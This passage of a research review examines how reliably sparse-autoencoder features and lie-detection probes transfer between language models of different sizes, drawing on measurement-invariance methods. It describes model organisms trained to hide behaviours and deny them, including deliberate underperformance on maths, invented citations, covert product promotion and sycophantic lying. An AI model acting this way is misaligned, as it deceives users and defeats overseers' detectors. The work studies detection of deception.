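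Splitting can go much further when a concept varies along several dimensions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points on a circle. More features kept lowering the training loss, because each could cover a shorter arc. In a simulation with one common concept of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million features captured only 3 million distinct concepts, because most of its features covered the common one. But when the points also varied in their distance from the circle's centre, extra features soon stopped helping. Whether common concepts take up most of the features in real language models is an open question.

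Feature absorption is harder to notice. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a "math" feature that does not fire on a text about algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature fires instead. Training encourages this because it favors having fewer active features. In the deception example, a specific feature for denying a secret might fire in place of the general deception feature on 30 of the 100 deceptive transcripts. The general feature's firing rate would fall from 10% to 7%, but the texts that activate it most strongly would still look like examples of deception in general.

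Tian and colleagues measured the sensitivity of features, or how reliably they activate when they should. They gave a language model passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and calculated the share that also activated the feature. In dictionaries for a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Poor imitations do not seem to explain the failures, since human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

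The model was the same throughout, so the decline in sensitivity comes from the dictionaries. A fall from 0.93 to 0.86 would make a feature fire about 8% less often on relevant text. The averages cover only fairly common features that still fire on short excerpts, which excluded 51% of features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. Individual features can be much less sensitive than average. Of 1,347 features with clear interpretations in the widest dictionary, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages.

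### Two dictionaries for one model

Before attributing a mismatch to model size, researchers need to know how often features fail to match when the model is the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. They paired the features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared.

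Later studies with more lenient rules found that a higher share of features reappeared across runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared only decoder vectors and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Lim and colleagues also compared decoder vectors and required a match in each of two other runs.

| Study | Model | Features | Shared or stable |
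|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | 45% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 12,288 | 67% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-410M | 16,384 | 56% |

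Pythia-160M appears twice, with 42% and 67%. The two studies differ in matching rule, dictionary width and the part of the network they read, so neither figure can serve as a baseline for a study with other settings.

The table also doesn't clearly show whether features are less stable in larger models. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger models, but they also found less overlap in wider dictionaries for the same model, and the Llama dictionary was by far the widest. Gemma 2 2B is more than ten times the size of GPT-2, yet its features were more stable at the same dictionary width. Lim and colleagues trained the dictionaries for Pythia-410M on half as much text as those for the two smaller models, and longer training raises stability.

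The autoencoder's settings can matter more than any of this. In Pythia-70M, raising the number of active features per token from 64 to 256 cut the share of stable features from 64% to 3%. Many features in the 256-feature setting never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

The share of features that match between a small model and a large one should be compared with the share that match between two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds. If 24% match across sizes and 30% match within the same model under the same rule, the cross-size rate is 80% of the same-model rate, so the 24% alone does not show that the models have little in common. Part of the remaining gap could also come from errors in the map between the models, which the same-model comparison does not need. Similarly, a small-model feature with no counterpart in the large model is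 not evidence of a difference if it also disappears when the small model's dictionary is retrained.

Even these baselines may be somewhat too high. In all three studies, every run processed the training text in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match.

### Feature spaces in small and large models

Lan and colleagues compared whole sets of matched features rather than single pairs. They paired features by correlation, lined up the two models' decoder vectors, and applied singular value canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the linear combinations in each set that correlate best with those in the other and averages the correlations. A middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for features paired at random. A stricter measure, of whether features that lie close together in one model also do so in the other, gave 0.195,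 compared with 0.0004 for random pairs.

These results show that the arrangement of the matched features is not arbitrary. But random pairing is a weak baseline, because it does not show how close the score comes to that of two dictionaries for the same model. The filters were also strict. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, required each pair to share a keyword among its top five tokens, and removed features that shared a partner. About 10% to 30% of the pairs remained, so the score of 0.70 describes a minority that the researchers selected partly for agreement.

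The Gemma dictionaries may have another weakness. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed, which could make features easier to match between layers of one model. The shared seed probably matters less in comparisons between models whose activation vectors differ in length, because it then gives different starting vectors.

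Features matched better for some concepts than for others. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 pairs of emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the same features were shuffled into different pairs. Between the 2-billion-parameter models from two generations of Gemma, 21 pairs of country features scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 when shuffled, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Lan and colleagues did not report a group of deception features.

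Chen and colleagues avoided matching features by moving a dictionary from a small model to a large one. They mapped the large model's activations into the small model's space, applied the small model's dictionary there, and mapped the result back. Because both maps are affine, this is equivalent to giving the large model a new dictionary in which each feature keeps its original number. The new dictionary reconstructed activations better than a random dictionary but clearly worse than one trained on the large model. Between the two Gemma 2 models, it left as much as 42% of the variance unexplained, partly because its features span at most 2,304 of the large model's 3,584 dimensions.

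The transferred dictionary was more useful as a starting point for further training. In the Pythia models, it cut the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variance by 30% to 50%. Its features also changed less during training than randomly initialized ones. This might make features easier to compare across model sizes, but some of their agreement would then come from the shared starting point.

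The type of feature affects how well it transfers. Chen and colleagues used a language model to rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the meaning. They called features that fired on every version structural, and the rest semantic. Between two sizes of GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. A feature for deception would presumably be semantic, so the average for a whole dictionary is a poor predictor of how well it would transfer.

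### One dictionary for several models

Joint training offers another way to give two models common features. A crosscoder computes one set of feature activations f from both models' activations on the same text, and then reconstructs each model with its own decoder vectors:

h_A ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ and h_B ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are its decoder vectors in models A and B. This solves the numbering problem, but since fᵢ is the same number for both models, the activations can never show that a case has more of a concept in one model than in the other. Any difference has to appear in the decoder vectors. Researchers usually compare their lengths:

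R = |dᵢᴬ| / (|dᵢᴬ| + |dᵢᴮ|)

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 1 a feature found only in A.

The crosscoder training objective favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models lowers the total error more. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that crosscoders trained on artificial data with known concepts learned the concepts unique to one model later than the shared ones. They therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model, which recovered more of the unique concepts but wrongly labelled more shared ones as unique.

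*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) also concludes that the standard method overstates sharing. Its crosscoder for two independently trained models classed many features as shared even though each feature's decoder vectors in the two models had a cosine near zero. This is weak evidence because the two models' axes are unrelated, so a truly shared feature could also have a cosine near zero.

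*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, warns that decoder lengths can also mislead in the opposite direction, making features look too specific when training divides one shared mechanism among several features. As a control, the study trains a null crosscoder with the same settings and accepts the real one only if it has at least twice as many specific features as the null. A comparison of model sizes could use the same kind of control.

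Jiralerspong and Bricken applied their method to GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. They found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The models also differ in developer, architecture and training, so the feature need not be due to size. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen with all three random seeds, but one for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama with only two of the three. The researchers stress that an "exclusive" feature is a direction without a linear counterpart in the other model, which may still represent the concept.

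In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) come closer to providing common indicators. They trained one dictionary on four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters, and gave each model its own encoder and decoder. They selected the active features using all four models jointly in half of the training steps and using a single model in the other half. After training, each model therefore has its own activation for the same feature on the same text. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries.

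Selecting features jointly across models exaggerates the models' agreement. Ognev and colleagues retrained SPARC, an earlier joint design, for comparison. Its explained variance in Gemma 3 was 0.63 when features were selected jointly across all four models and 0.25 when they were selected using Gemma alone. SPARC's features also correlated better across models than SharedSAE's under joint selection, but worse when features were selected separately for each model.

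When features were selected separately for each model, the median correlation of a SharedSAE feature between models was about 0.79, 1.8 times as high as for separate dictionaries matched afterwards. But of the 128 features selected per token in each model, on average only 59 were the same in all four. A feature selected in one model was therefore not selected in at least one of the other three more than half of the time. This could mean that the feature starts to fire at different levels in different models, which would violate scalar invariance, or that the models process the text differently. Correlations cannot show which explanation is right, because they ignore differences in units.

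The features also matched across models more closely in meaning than in function. About 17% of them had a clear automatic description in at least one model, and those descriptions usually fitted the other models too. Scores for how the features affect a model's output correlated at only 0.48 between models.

Training directly rewards part of the agreement, and Ognev and colleagues did not test larger models. Their design would still suit comparing models of different sizes within one family. Researchers could train the dictionary on ordinary text, select features separately for each model, and then compare loadings and intercepts on labelled transcripts not used in training.

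### Shared units or one useful decomposition

Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one useful way among many to divide up activation space. Even after nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others, and many of the unmatched features had clear interpretations. Some researchers hope that features are the real units in which models represent the world, and that a good enough autoencoder would list them all, but Paulo and Belrose reject this view. If it were right, matching across sizes would be a search for features that exist in both models, and a failed match would point to either a real difference or a fault in training.

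Gerasimov and colleagues provide evidence for both views. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. Many features were stable, reappearing in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. When they repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so stability depends on something the model has learned. Automatic interpretation could not reliably distinguish the trained model from the random one, because features from the random model also received convincing descriptions.

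The unstable features were not pure noise, however, because together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Each run divided that region differently. For example, one dictionary might place two features in a plane at 0° and 100°, and another might place them at 50° and 150°. None of the features match, since the closest pairs across the two dictionaries are 50° apart (a cosine of 0.64), but comparing the planes would show no difference because both dictionaries span the same one.

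This favours comparing groups of features that together cover a concept. A single deception feature is a sensible indicator only if it reappears across seeds in both models. It might, since the unstable features in GPT-2 mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and capital letters, while stable ones more often reflected phrases and broader meanings.

Testing stability normally means training several dictionaries for each model, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Lim and colleagues estimated stability with less compute by training a classifier to predict it from six statistics of a single dictionary, including how close each feature's decoder vector lies to its nearest neighbours. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M predicted which features were stable in Pythia-410M with an AUROC of 0.82, almost as high as one trained on Pythia-410M itself (0.83).

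On GPT-2, the same classifier did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41. One of the six statistics, a feature's contribution to the reconstruction, varied 142 times as widely in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M and largely determined the predictions. Standardising the statistics within GPT-2 raised the AUROC to 0.77.

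## Outside evidence: verified beliefs and trained deception

An invariance test compares the indicators, whether features or probe readings, only with one another. It can show that they reflect the same construct in two models, but not which construct that is.

Suppose a probe responds to odd-looking text. In the test data, 80 of 100 lies and 20 of 100 honest answers look odd. The probe flags exactly these answers in both models, so it catches 80% of the lies with a 20% false alarm rate. It also passes the configural, metric and scalar tests if its readings after four follow-up questions all reflect oddness, with equal loadings and intercepts in the two models. On new data where lies and honest answers look equally odd, it would do no better than guessing in either model. To discover this failure, a researcher needs evidence from outside the probe about which answers are lies, and therefore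 about what the model believes.

### Probes that agree on the wrong thing

Real probes can share the same error. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes from earlier work on questions such as "What is 7 + 6?", with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception gave inverted results on other tests. Most of these probes therefore seem to partly track whether an answer follows instructions. A researcher who used several of them as indicators could mistake their agreement for evidence that they measure honesty.

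Results in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B were broadly similar. But the Did-You-Lie probe, which had an AUROC of 0.14 on this test in Llama, was nearly perfect in Gemma 4. The same training method may therefore have produced probes that measure different things in Llama and Gemma 4.

Such confusion can arise whenever two labels coincide in the training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. With a rival they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained to play the game, the probe trained only with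 allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, and hence 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 for the true bit, although it may only have been reading a copy of the bit stated in the prompt.

Refitting a probe can switch it from one meaning to the other. Jayabahu reworded the system prompt for Llama 3.1 8B and trained a new probe on the new wording. The new and original probes both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit and the original had 0.986. Refitting a probe in a second model carries the same risk, and good validation results in both models would not rule it out.

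### Ways to establish what a model believes

The most common way to check what a model believes is to ask it the same question without any pressure to lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study published by Anthropic. They recorded a model's answer to a neutral question, asked again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. When another language model checked these cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the changes involved sycophancy, where a hint can randomly alter an unsure model's answer. A small model is presumably unsure more often, so this method may label more of its random changes as lies.

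Lucky guesses cause a similar problem. Suppose a large model knows the answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets about 85 right and knows the answers to 94% of those. A small model that knows only 20 gets about 40 right, half of them by luck. Requiring a model to answer each question correctly five times out of five removes nearly all the lucky guesses if each guess is independent, but not if the model always guesses the same option. The answer key also has to be right. Cooney and colleagues estimate that roughly a third of the questions in WMDP, a set of hazardous-knowledge questions often used in lie detection, may be mislabelled.

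When researchers know what a model knows, they can compare its lies with honest replies that have the same wording. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Lies* with the reply "I do not know the answer." In Llama 3.3 70B, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest. Directions built from deceptive and honest role-play mostly did no better than random directions at telling such lies from honest replies. Al Zami and colleagues also built a "knowledge direction" by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same denial. It separated lies from honest denials in two of four models, narrowly in a third and not at all in the fourth.

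Even when every reply is identical, the question can help reveal which replies are lies. EleutherAI, an open research group, paired one fixed "I don't know" reply with 60 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had always got wrong. Three other language models, reading only the text, identified the lies (the replies to questions Gemma could answer) with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to estimate Gemma's. A probe could likewise respond to how familiar a question looks, so researchers need to check that it detects more than familiarity.

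Stating facts in the context removes the need to question each model, but a model may read a fact without believing it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that beliefs created through the prompt were weaker than those produced by training on documents. Models dropped the prompted beliefs when challenged in longer conversations, even if they had been fine-tuned to adopt facts from the prompt. A small model may also lose track of a stated fact in a long transcript.

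Researchers can instead give a model a belief by training it on synthetic documents that treat the belief as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that this works best when the documents are consistent and state the claim directly, and that the apparent credibility of their sources matters little. The same documents need not produce equally firm beliefs in models of every size. For example, a small model might learn to repeat a statement without using it anywhere else.

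Finally, a model may state its belief in its written reasoning. This evidence is useful only if the model reasons in text and the text reflects what drives the answer. Small models may be worse at reporting on themselves. When Hopkins and colleagues asked models whether they had lied, Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 and Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, while smaller models were near chance.

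Size is only part of the explanation. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models 40 questions about each of four hidden behaviours that none of them had. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, but two newer Qwen models with 27 billion parameters did so on at most 2.5%.

### The circularity of verified lies

All of these methods run into the circularity mentioned earlier, which Cooney and colleagues take from work by Smith and colleagues. The argument runs as follows:

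1. A statement is a lie only if the model believes it to be false.
2. To measure how well a detector finds lies, researchers need cases that they already know to be lies.
3. They therefore need evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it says in those cases.
4. Any procedure that provides such evidence is itself a way of detecting lies, at least in some setting.
5. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some procedure already detects.

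A detector's accuracy on the test set may therefore not carry over to lies that no procedure detects, because those lies could be harder for every detector to catch.

Testing can still be useful despite this argument, because the fourth premise allows the verifying procedure to use information that the detector lacks, such as the model's reasoning or its answers in another conversation. Engineers similarly calibrate cheap thermometers against expensive ones. However, the test still includes only cases that the verifying procedure can detect, and nobody knows how strongly being detectable by one method predicts being detectable by another.

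Selection can also distort a comparison between model sizes. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on blatant lies and 0.65 on subtle ones in both a small model and a large one, and each model tells equal numbers of the two. If the large model's reasoning reveals both kinds, the probe's measured AUROC in that model is 0.80. If the small model's reasoning reveals only the blatant lies, the probe's measured AUROC there is 0.95. The probe would appear to work better in the small model, although it works equally well in both.

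### Thirteen models with a hidden behaviour

A model trained to deny something may have learned the denial as a reflex, or may have come to believe it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said, so they built 13 new organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours. One organism secretly assumes that the user is a woman, another invents academic citations, and a third deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong when they are in English.

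To build each organism, they wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and had the base model answer about 2,000 questions with that prompt. Another model lightly edited the answers and reasoning. They then fine-tuned the base model on the edited text, without the system prompt. The resulting organism reasons openly about its behaviour but denies it in its visible answer.

The researchers kept only lies where the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Training had also covered the reasoning, so it could have been another learned script. They therefore tested some organisms on tasks outside the training data, such as translating a sentence into French where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the hidden belief in 60% of such cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new questions, the mathematics organisms reasoned about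 underperforming. These results are good evidence that the beliefs influence behaviour, but they do not prove that the belief is active whenever the model denies it.

Detection was much worse than for prompted lies in the base models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
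| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These figures are medians. An AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, so about half of the Apollo probe's fall comes from weaker separation and half from its badly placed threshold. The judge that reads the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning reveals.

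To test whether fine-tuning caused the fall, Cooney and colleagues gave the system prompts for the gender behaviour to a Qwen 3.5 27B that had not been fine-tuned. The Did-You-Lie probe still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably explains its fall on the trained gender organisms. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 even on the prompted model.

A possible reason is that the Apollo probe partly detects an instruction to deceive. In the main test of prompted lying, lies and honest answers come with different system prompts. With the gender behaviour, the model answers every question under the same prompt, so the instruction cannot separate lies from honest answers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* supports this explanation, because the choice of instruction explained most of the variation in probe performance, while the training data explained only 2.5%.

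### Do the FIBS results conflict?

Hollinsworth and colleagues report much better results on seven of the same organisms, all built on Qwen 3.6 27B, and an eighth of their own called bird-labs. They trained their main probe, a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens, on FIBS separately in each organism. They removed the written reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and used the contrast between the two filled-in replies. In the table, self-report is how strongly the organism itself favours the admitting reply over the denying one.

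| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud provider (bird-labs) | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
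| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms in mathematics | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The two studies report different measures, an AUROC above 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52, so they conflict less than those numbers suggest. The FIBS probe detected a median of 40% of lies at a 2% false-alarm rate, which gives a balanced accuracy of about (0.40 + 0.98)/2 = 0.69. That is close to the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65, even though Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold on each organism's own honest answers.

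A difference in ranking remains. In a closer comparison that used honest answers to control questions, the FIBS probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.75. Simpler single-layer probes trained on FIBS had medians of 0.74 to 0.86, so the more complex probe accounts for nearly half of the gap even against the best single-layer probe. The rest could come from the training data, the questions or the use of only one base model. The FIBS probe's input here also included the organism's reasoning, and both studies had selected lies that the reasoning reveals.

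A probe's failure can be hard to interpret, as with the mathematics organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when it is just asked about it. A second detector, which uses a language model to interpret activations, also performed worst on this organism out of the eight. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the organism getting a question wrong.

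This explanation is plausible, but it risks making the probe impossible to refute, since any missed lie could be explained by a missing belief. The added example may also have helped because a visible wrong answer in the conversation contradicts the later denial, which turns a hidden lie into the kind of contextual falsehood the probe was trained on.

### The same denial in two contexts

Bird-labs provides a cleaner test because the same weights can produce either a lie or an honest denial. One line of the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise or a free customer. With enterprise customers, the organism steers users who ask about graphics processors towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With free customers, training kept it close to the original model. On new questions, it recommended the company in 158 of 159 enterprise cases and in none of 159 free cases.

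At a threshold that gave about 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free ones, so neither the wording of the question nor the act of denying explains its readings well. However, in the free context, the probe still tended to score denials of this goal above honest answers about other goals, with an AUROC of 0.745. If it responded only to lies, the AUROC should be near 0.5. The questions may differ in some other way, or a trace of the goal may remain active.

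Whether such a result counts as a success depends on whose belief defines a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-customer persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. von Klinski and colleagues instead use the beliefs of the default assistant, so they count a model playing a flat-earther as lying when it says the Earth is flat. A probe that follows the persona's belief is right only if that belief is the standard. If large models take on personas more fully than small ones, the choice of definition could change how they compare.

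### Transfer between kinds of lie

A detector may fail on lies that the belief check didn't cover. Hopkins and colleagues collected lies in 12 settings, including sycophancy, deliberate underperformance and false explanations of an answer. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half of the kinds of lie. On those kinds, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, it was about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

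Detectors transferred better between kinds of deception that were similar on the surface. Training on a model's false claims that it could not draw with text characters helped detect deliberate losses at chess, which also involve pretended inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest three explanations: the model may have no access to its reasons for an answer, some answers labelled as lies may be reflexes, and the context may change what the model believes. In the last two cases, the labels would be wrong. These detectors were whole fine-tuned models, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes.

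EleutherAI found the same weakness when it tested five linear probes on a wide range of datasets, after taking part in a lie-detection competition in July 2026. Each probe rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset. The competition's baselines show how this can mislead a comparison between models. On one dataset, a probe had an AUROC of 0.95 in Qwen 3.5 27B and 0.48 in Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. On another, the figures were 0.62 and 0.55. Someone who used only the first dataset might conclude that lies are much harder to detect in the larger model.

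The effect of model size can also depend on the type of lie. In their study of preference learning, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a detector trained on Llama's own responses separated spontaneous lies from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.61 at 8 billion parameters and 0.72 at 70 billion. For a detector trained on other models' responses, the figures were 0.54 and 0.53. The smaller model produced only 271 spontaneous lies and the larger one 122, so the rise from 0.61 to 0.72 is about two standard errors.

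### Trained deception at other sizes

All the organisms in both hidden-goal studies have 27 billion parameters, so neither study shows how detection of trained lies changes with size. We can't infer this from the rise in accuracy on prompted lies, because detectors that did well on prompted lies did badly on trained ones in models of the same size.

Building the same organism at several sizes would help, but the same training might not instil the same belief. False labels pull AUROC towards 0.5. If 90% of the large model's denials contradicted a belief it held, but only 50% of the small model's did, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on real lies in both models would appear to score 0.905 on the large one and 0.725 on the small one. Researchers would need to repeat tests such as the French translations at each size, and compare detection only where both models use the belief.

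The closest evidence comes from politically sensitive questions, which models developed in China sometimes answer falsely without being prompted to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on the Qwen3.5 family and found AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80 at 2 billion parameters and at least 0.98 at 9 billion and above. They also set thresholds in each model so that the probes flagged 5% of honest FIBS transcripts. At these thresholds, three of the four probes in the smallest model flagged most of the honest political answers.

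This looks like a failure of invariance, but it is unclear what the models believed. A judge established only that the answers were false, and a 2-billion-parameter model may not know the facts. The honest answers in each model also came from only 2 to 22 questions, so the probes may have responded partly to the topic.

The multiple-choice experiment with hints, described earlier, checks belief better. Hollinsworth and colleagues again set thresholds for 5% false alarms on FIBS. In Qwen3.5 2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, their two more complex probes raised false alarms on 20% to 97% of honest answers. In the larger models, their main probe did so on 0% to 7%. Ignorance of the facts probably doesn't explain the small models' false alarms, because the experiment used only questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. The small models may instead have had trouble with the follow-up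 question, which asked whether they would have given the same answer without the answer key.

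## How much invariance a comparison needs

A researcher who uses a probe only to decide which of one model's transcripts to read first can ignore other models. Someone who claims that a larger model deceives more than a smaller one needs much stronger evidence about the probe. The table lists what four common uses of a probe require.

| Use | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Ranking transcripts within one model | The probe works in that model; invariance between models is irrelevant |
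| Asking whether readings go with the same behaviours in two models | Configural invariance, plus metric invariance to compare slopes |
| Saying that the larger model deceives more | Scalar invariance for at least some indicators, and comparable transcripts |
| Reusing a threshold on a successor model | Scalar invariance and equal noise; for a flag to be equally strong evidence, also the same distribution of the construct |

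### From rankings to reused thresholds

A ranking of transcripts within one model depends only on the order of the readings, so their units and zero point don't matter. But the ranking can still need invariance between domains. Suppose half of the transcripts come from customer service and half from coding. If the intercept is 0.4 higher for coding, a coding transcript would rank above a customer service transcript with the same level of the construct.

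For the second use, a researcher might check whether a probe's readings rise with how often an agent misreports its test results. If they do in both models, the probe is tracking something related to misreporting in both. The sizes of the two correlations are harder to compare because they also depend on how noisy the readings are. If the construct correlates with misreporting at 0.6 in both models but explains 81% of the variance of the readings in the large model and 49% in the small one, the observed correlations are 0.54 and 0.42 (0.6 times the square root of each share). The noise does not bias the slope from a regression of the reading on the behaviour, but that slope doubles if the loading doubles. Both comparisons also assume that the behaviour and the reading are related only through the construct. A probe that responds to the length of a transcript could correlate with misreporting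 only because long tasks fail more often.

To claim that the larger model deceives more, a researcher compares the two models' average probe readings, and any difference in intercepts becomes part of the gap between them. How much this matters depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the loadings are 1 and the average reading is 1.0 higher in the large model. If the researcher can show that the intercepts differ by at most 0.3, the construct is higher by between 0.7 and 1.3, and the conclusion holds. If the gap were 0.2, the same uncertainty would leave even the direction of the difference unknown. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, notes that some methodologists recommend judging violations of invariance by their effect on the conclusion. Both models also need the same opportunities to lie, because even a perfect probe will find more deception in a model that faces more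 reasons to deceive.

Reusing a threshold is the most demanding of the four. With equal loadings, intercepts and noise, equally severe cases have the same chance of being flagged in both models. But a human reviewer who sees a flagged transcript wants to know how severe the case is. Sočan shows that scalar invariance does not guarantee that two people from different groups with the same score have the same expected level of the trait. That also requires the groups to have the same average on the trait and the same reliability ω (omega), the share of the score's variance that the trait explains.

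Write C for a reading converted to construct units, by subtracting the intercept and dividing by the loading, and κ (kappa) for the model's average on the construct. As with a noisy matching score in a DIF test, the expected construct value of the case lies between the two:

κ(1 − ω) + ωC

A reading of C = 2 gives an expected construct value of 1.2 in a model with κ = 0 and ω = 0.6, and 1.85 in a successor with κ = 0.5 and ω = 0.9. The same reading therefore indicates a more serious case in the successor, even though the two models have equal loadings and intercepts.

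The effect can be small in practice. Sočan reanalysed a resilience questionnaire that passed the scalar test for people with more and less education. Average resilience differed by about a third of a standard deviation, and reliability (ω) was 0.79 in one group and 0.84 in the other. The resulting bias exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only among people who scored 12 or lower out of 40. It would disappear if the scores were perfectly reliable.

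### When only some indicators agree

Full scalar invariance is hard to achieve with real data, so psychometricians have developed several compromises. *Approximate Measurement Invariance*, by Lek, Oberski and colleagues, describes one called partial invariance, in which researchers treat small differences between groups as exactly zero and leave large ones free. An indicator with a free intercept no longer contributes to the comparison of averages. A single invariant indicator is enough to calculate the gap between two models, but the result can't be checked. Two indicators provide a check because they should imply the same gap. With four, if three agree, researchers can accept their estimate over the fourth's, although the three may be wrong.

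Approximate invariance lets every loading and intercept differ slightly. In the Bayesian form, the researcher assumes in advance that these differences are normally distributed around zero with a small spread. This suits cases with many small differences that roughly cancel out.

Asparouhov and Muthén introduced the alignment method in 2014. It starts from a factor model with loadings and intercepts estimated separately for each group, then chooses each group's average and spread on the construct to make the differences in loadings and intercepts as small as possible. The penalty for each difference grows roughly with its square root, which favours a few large differences over many medium ones. Bratt reports that Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested that comparisons would usually be valid if up to 20% of the loadings and intercepts differed, and later accepted higher shares.

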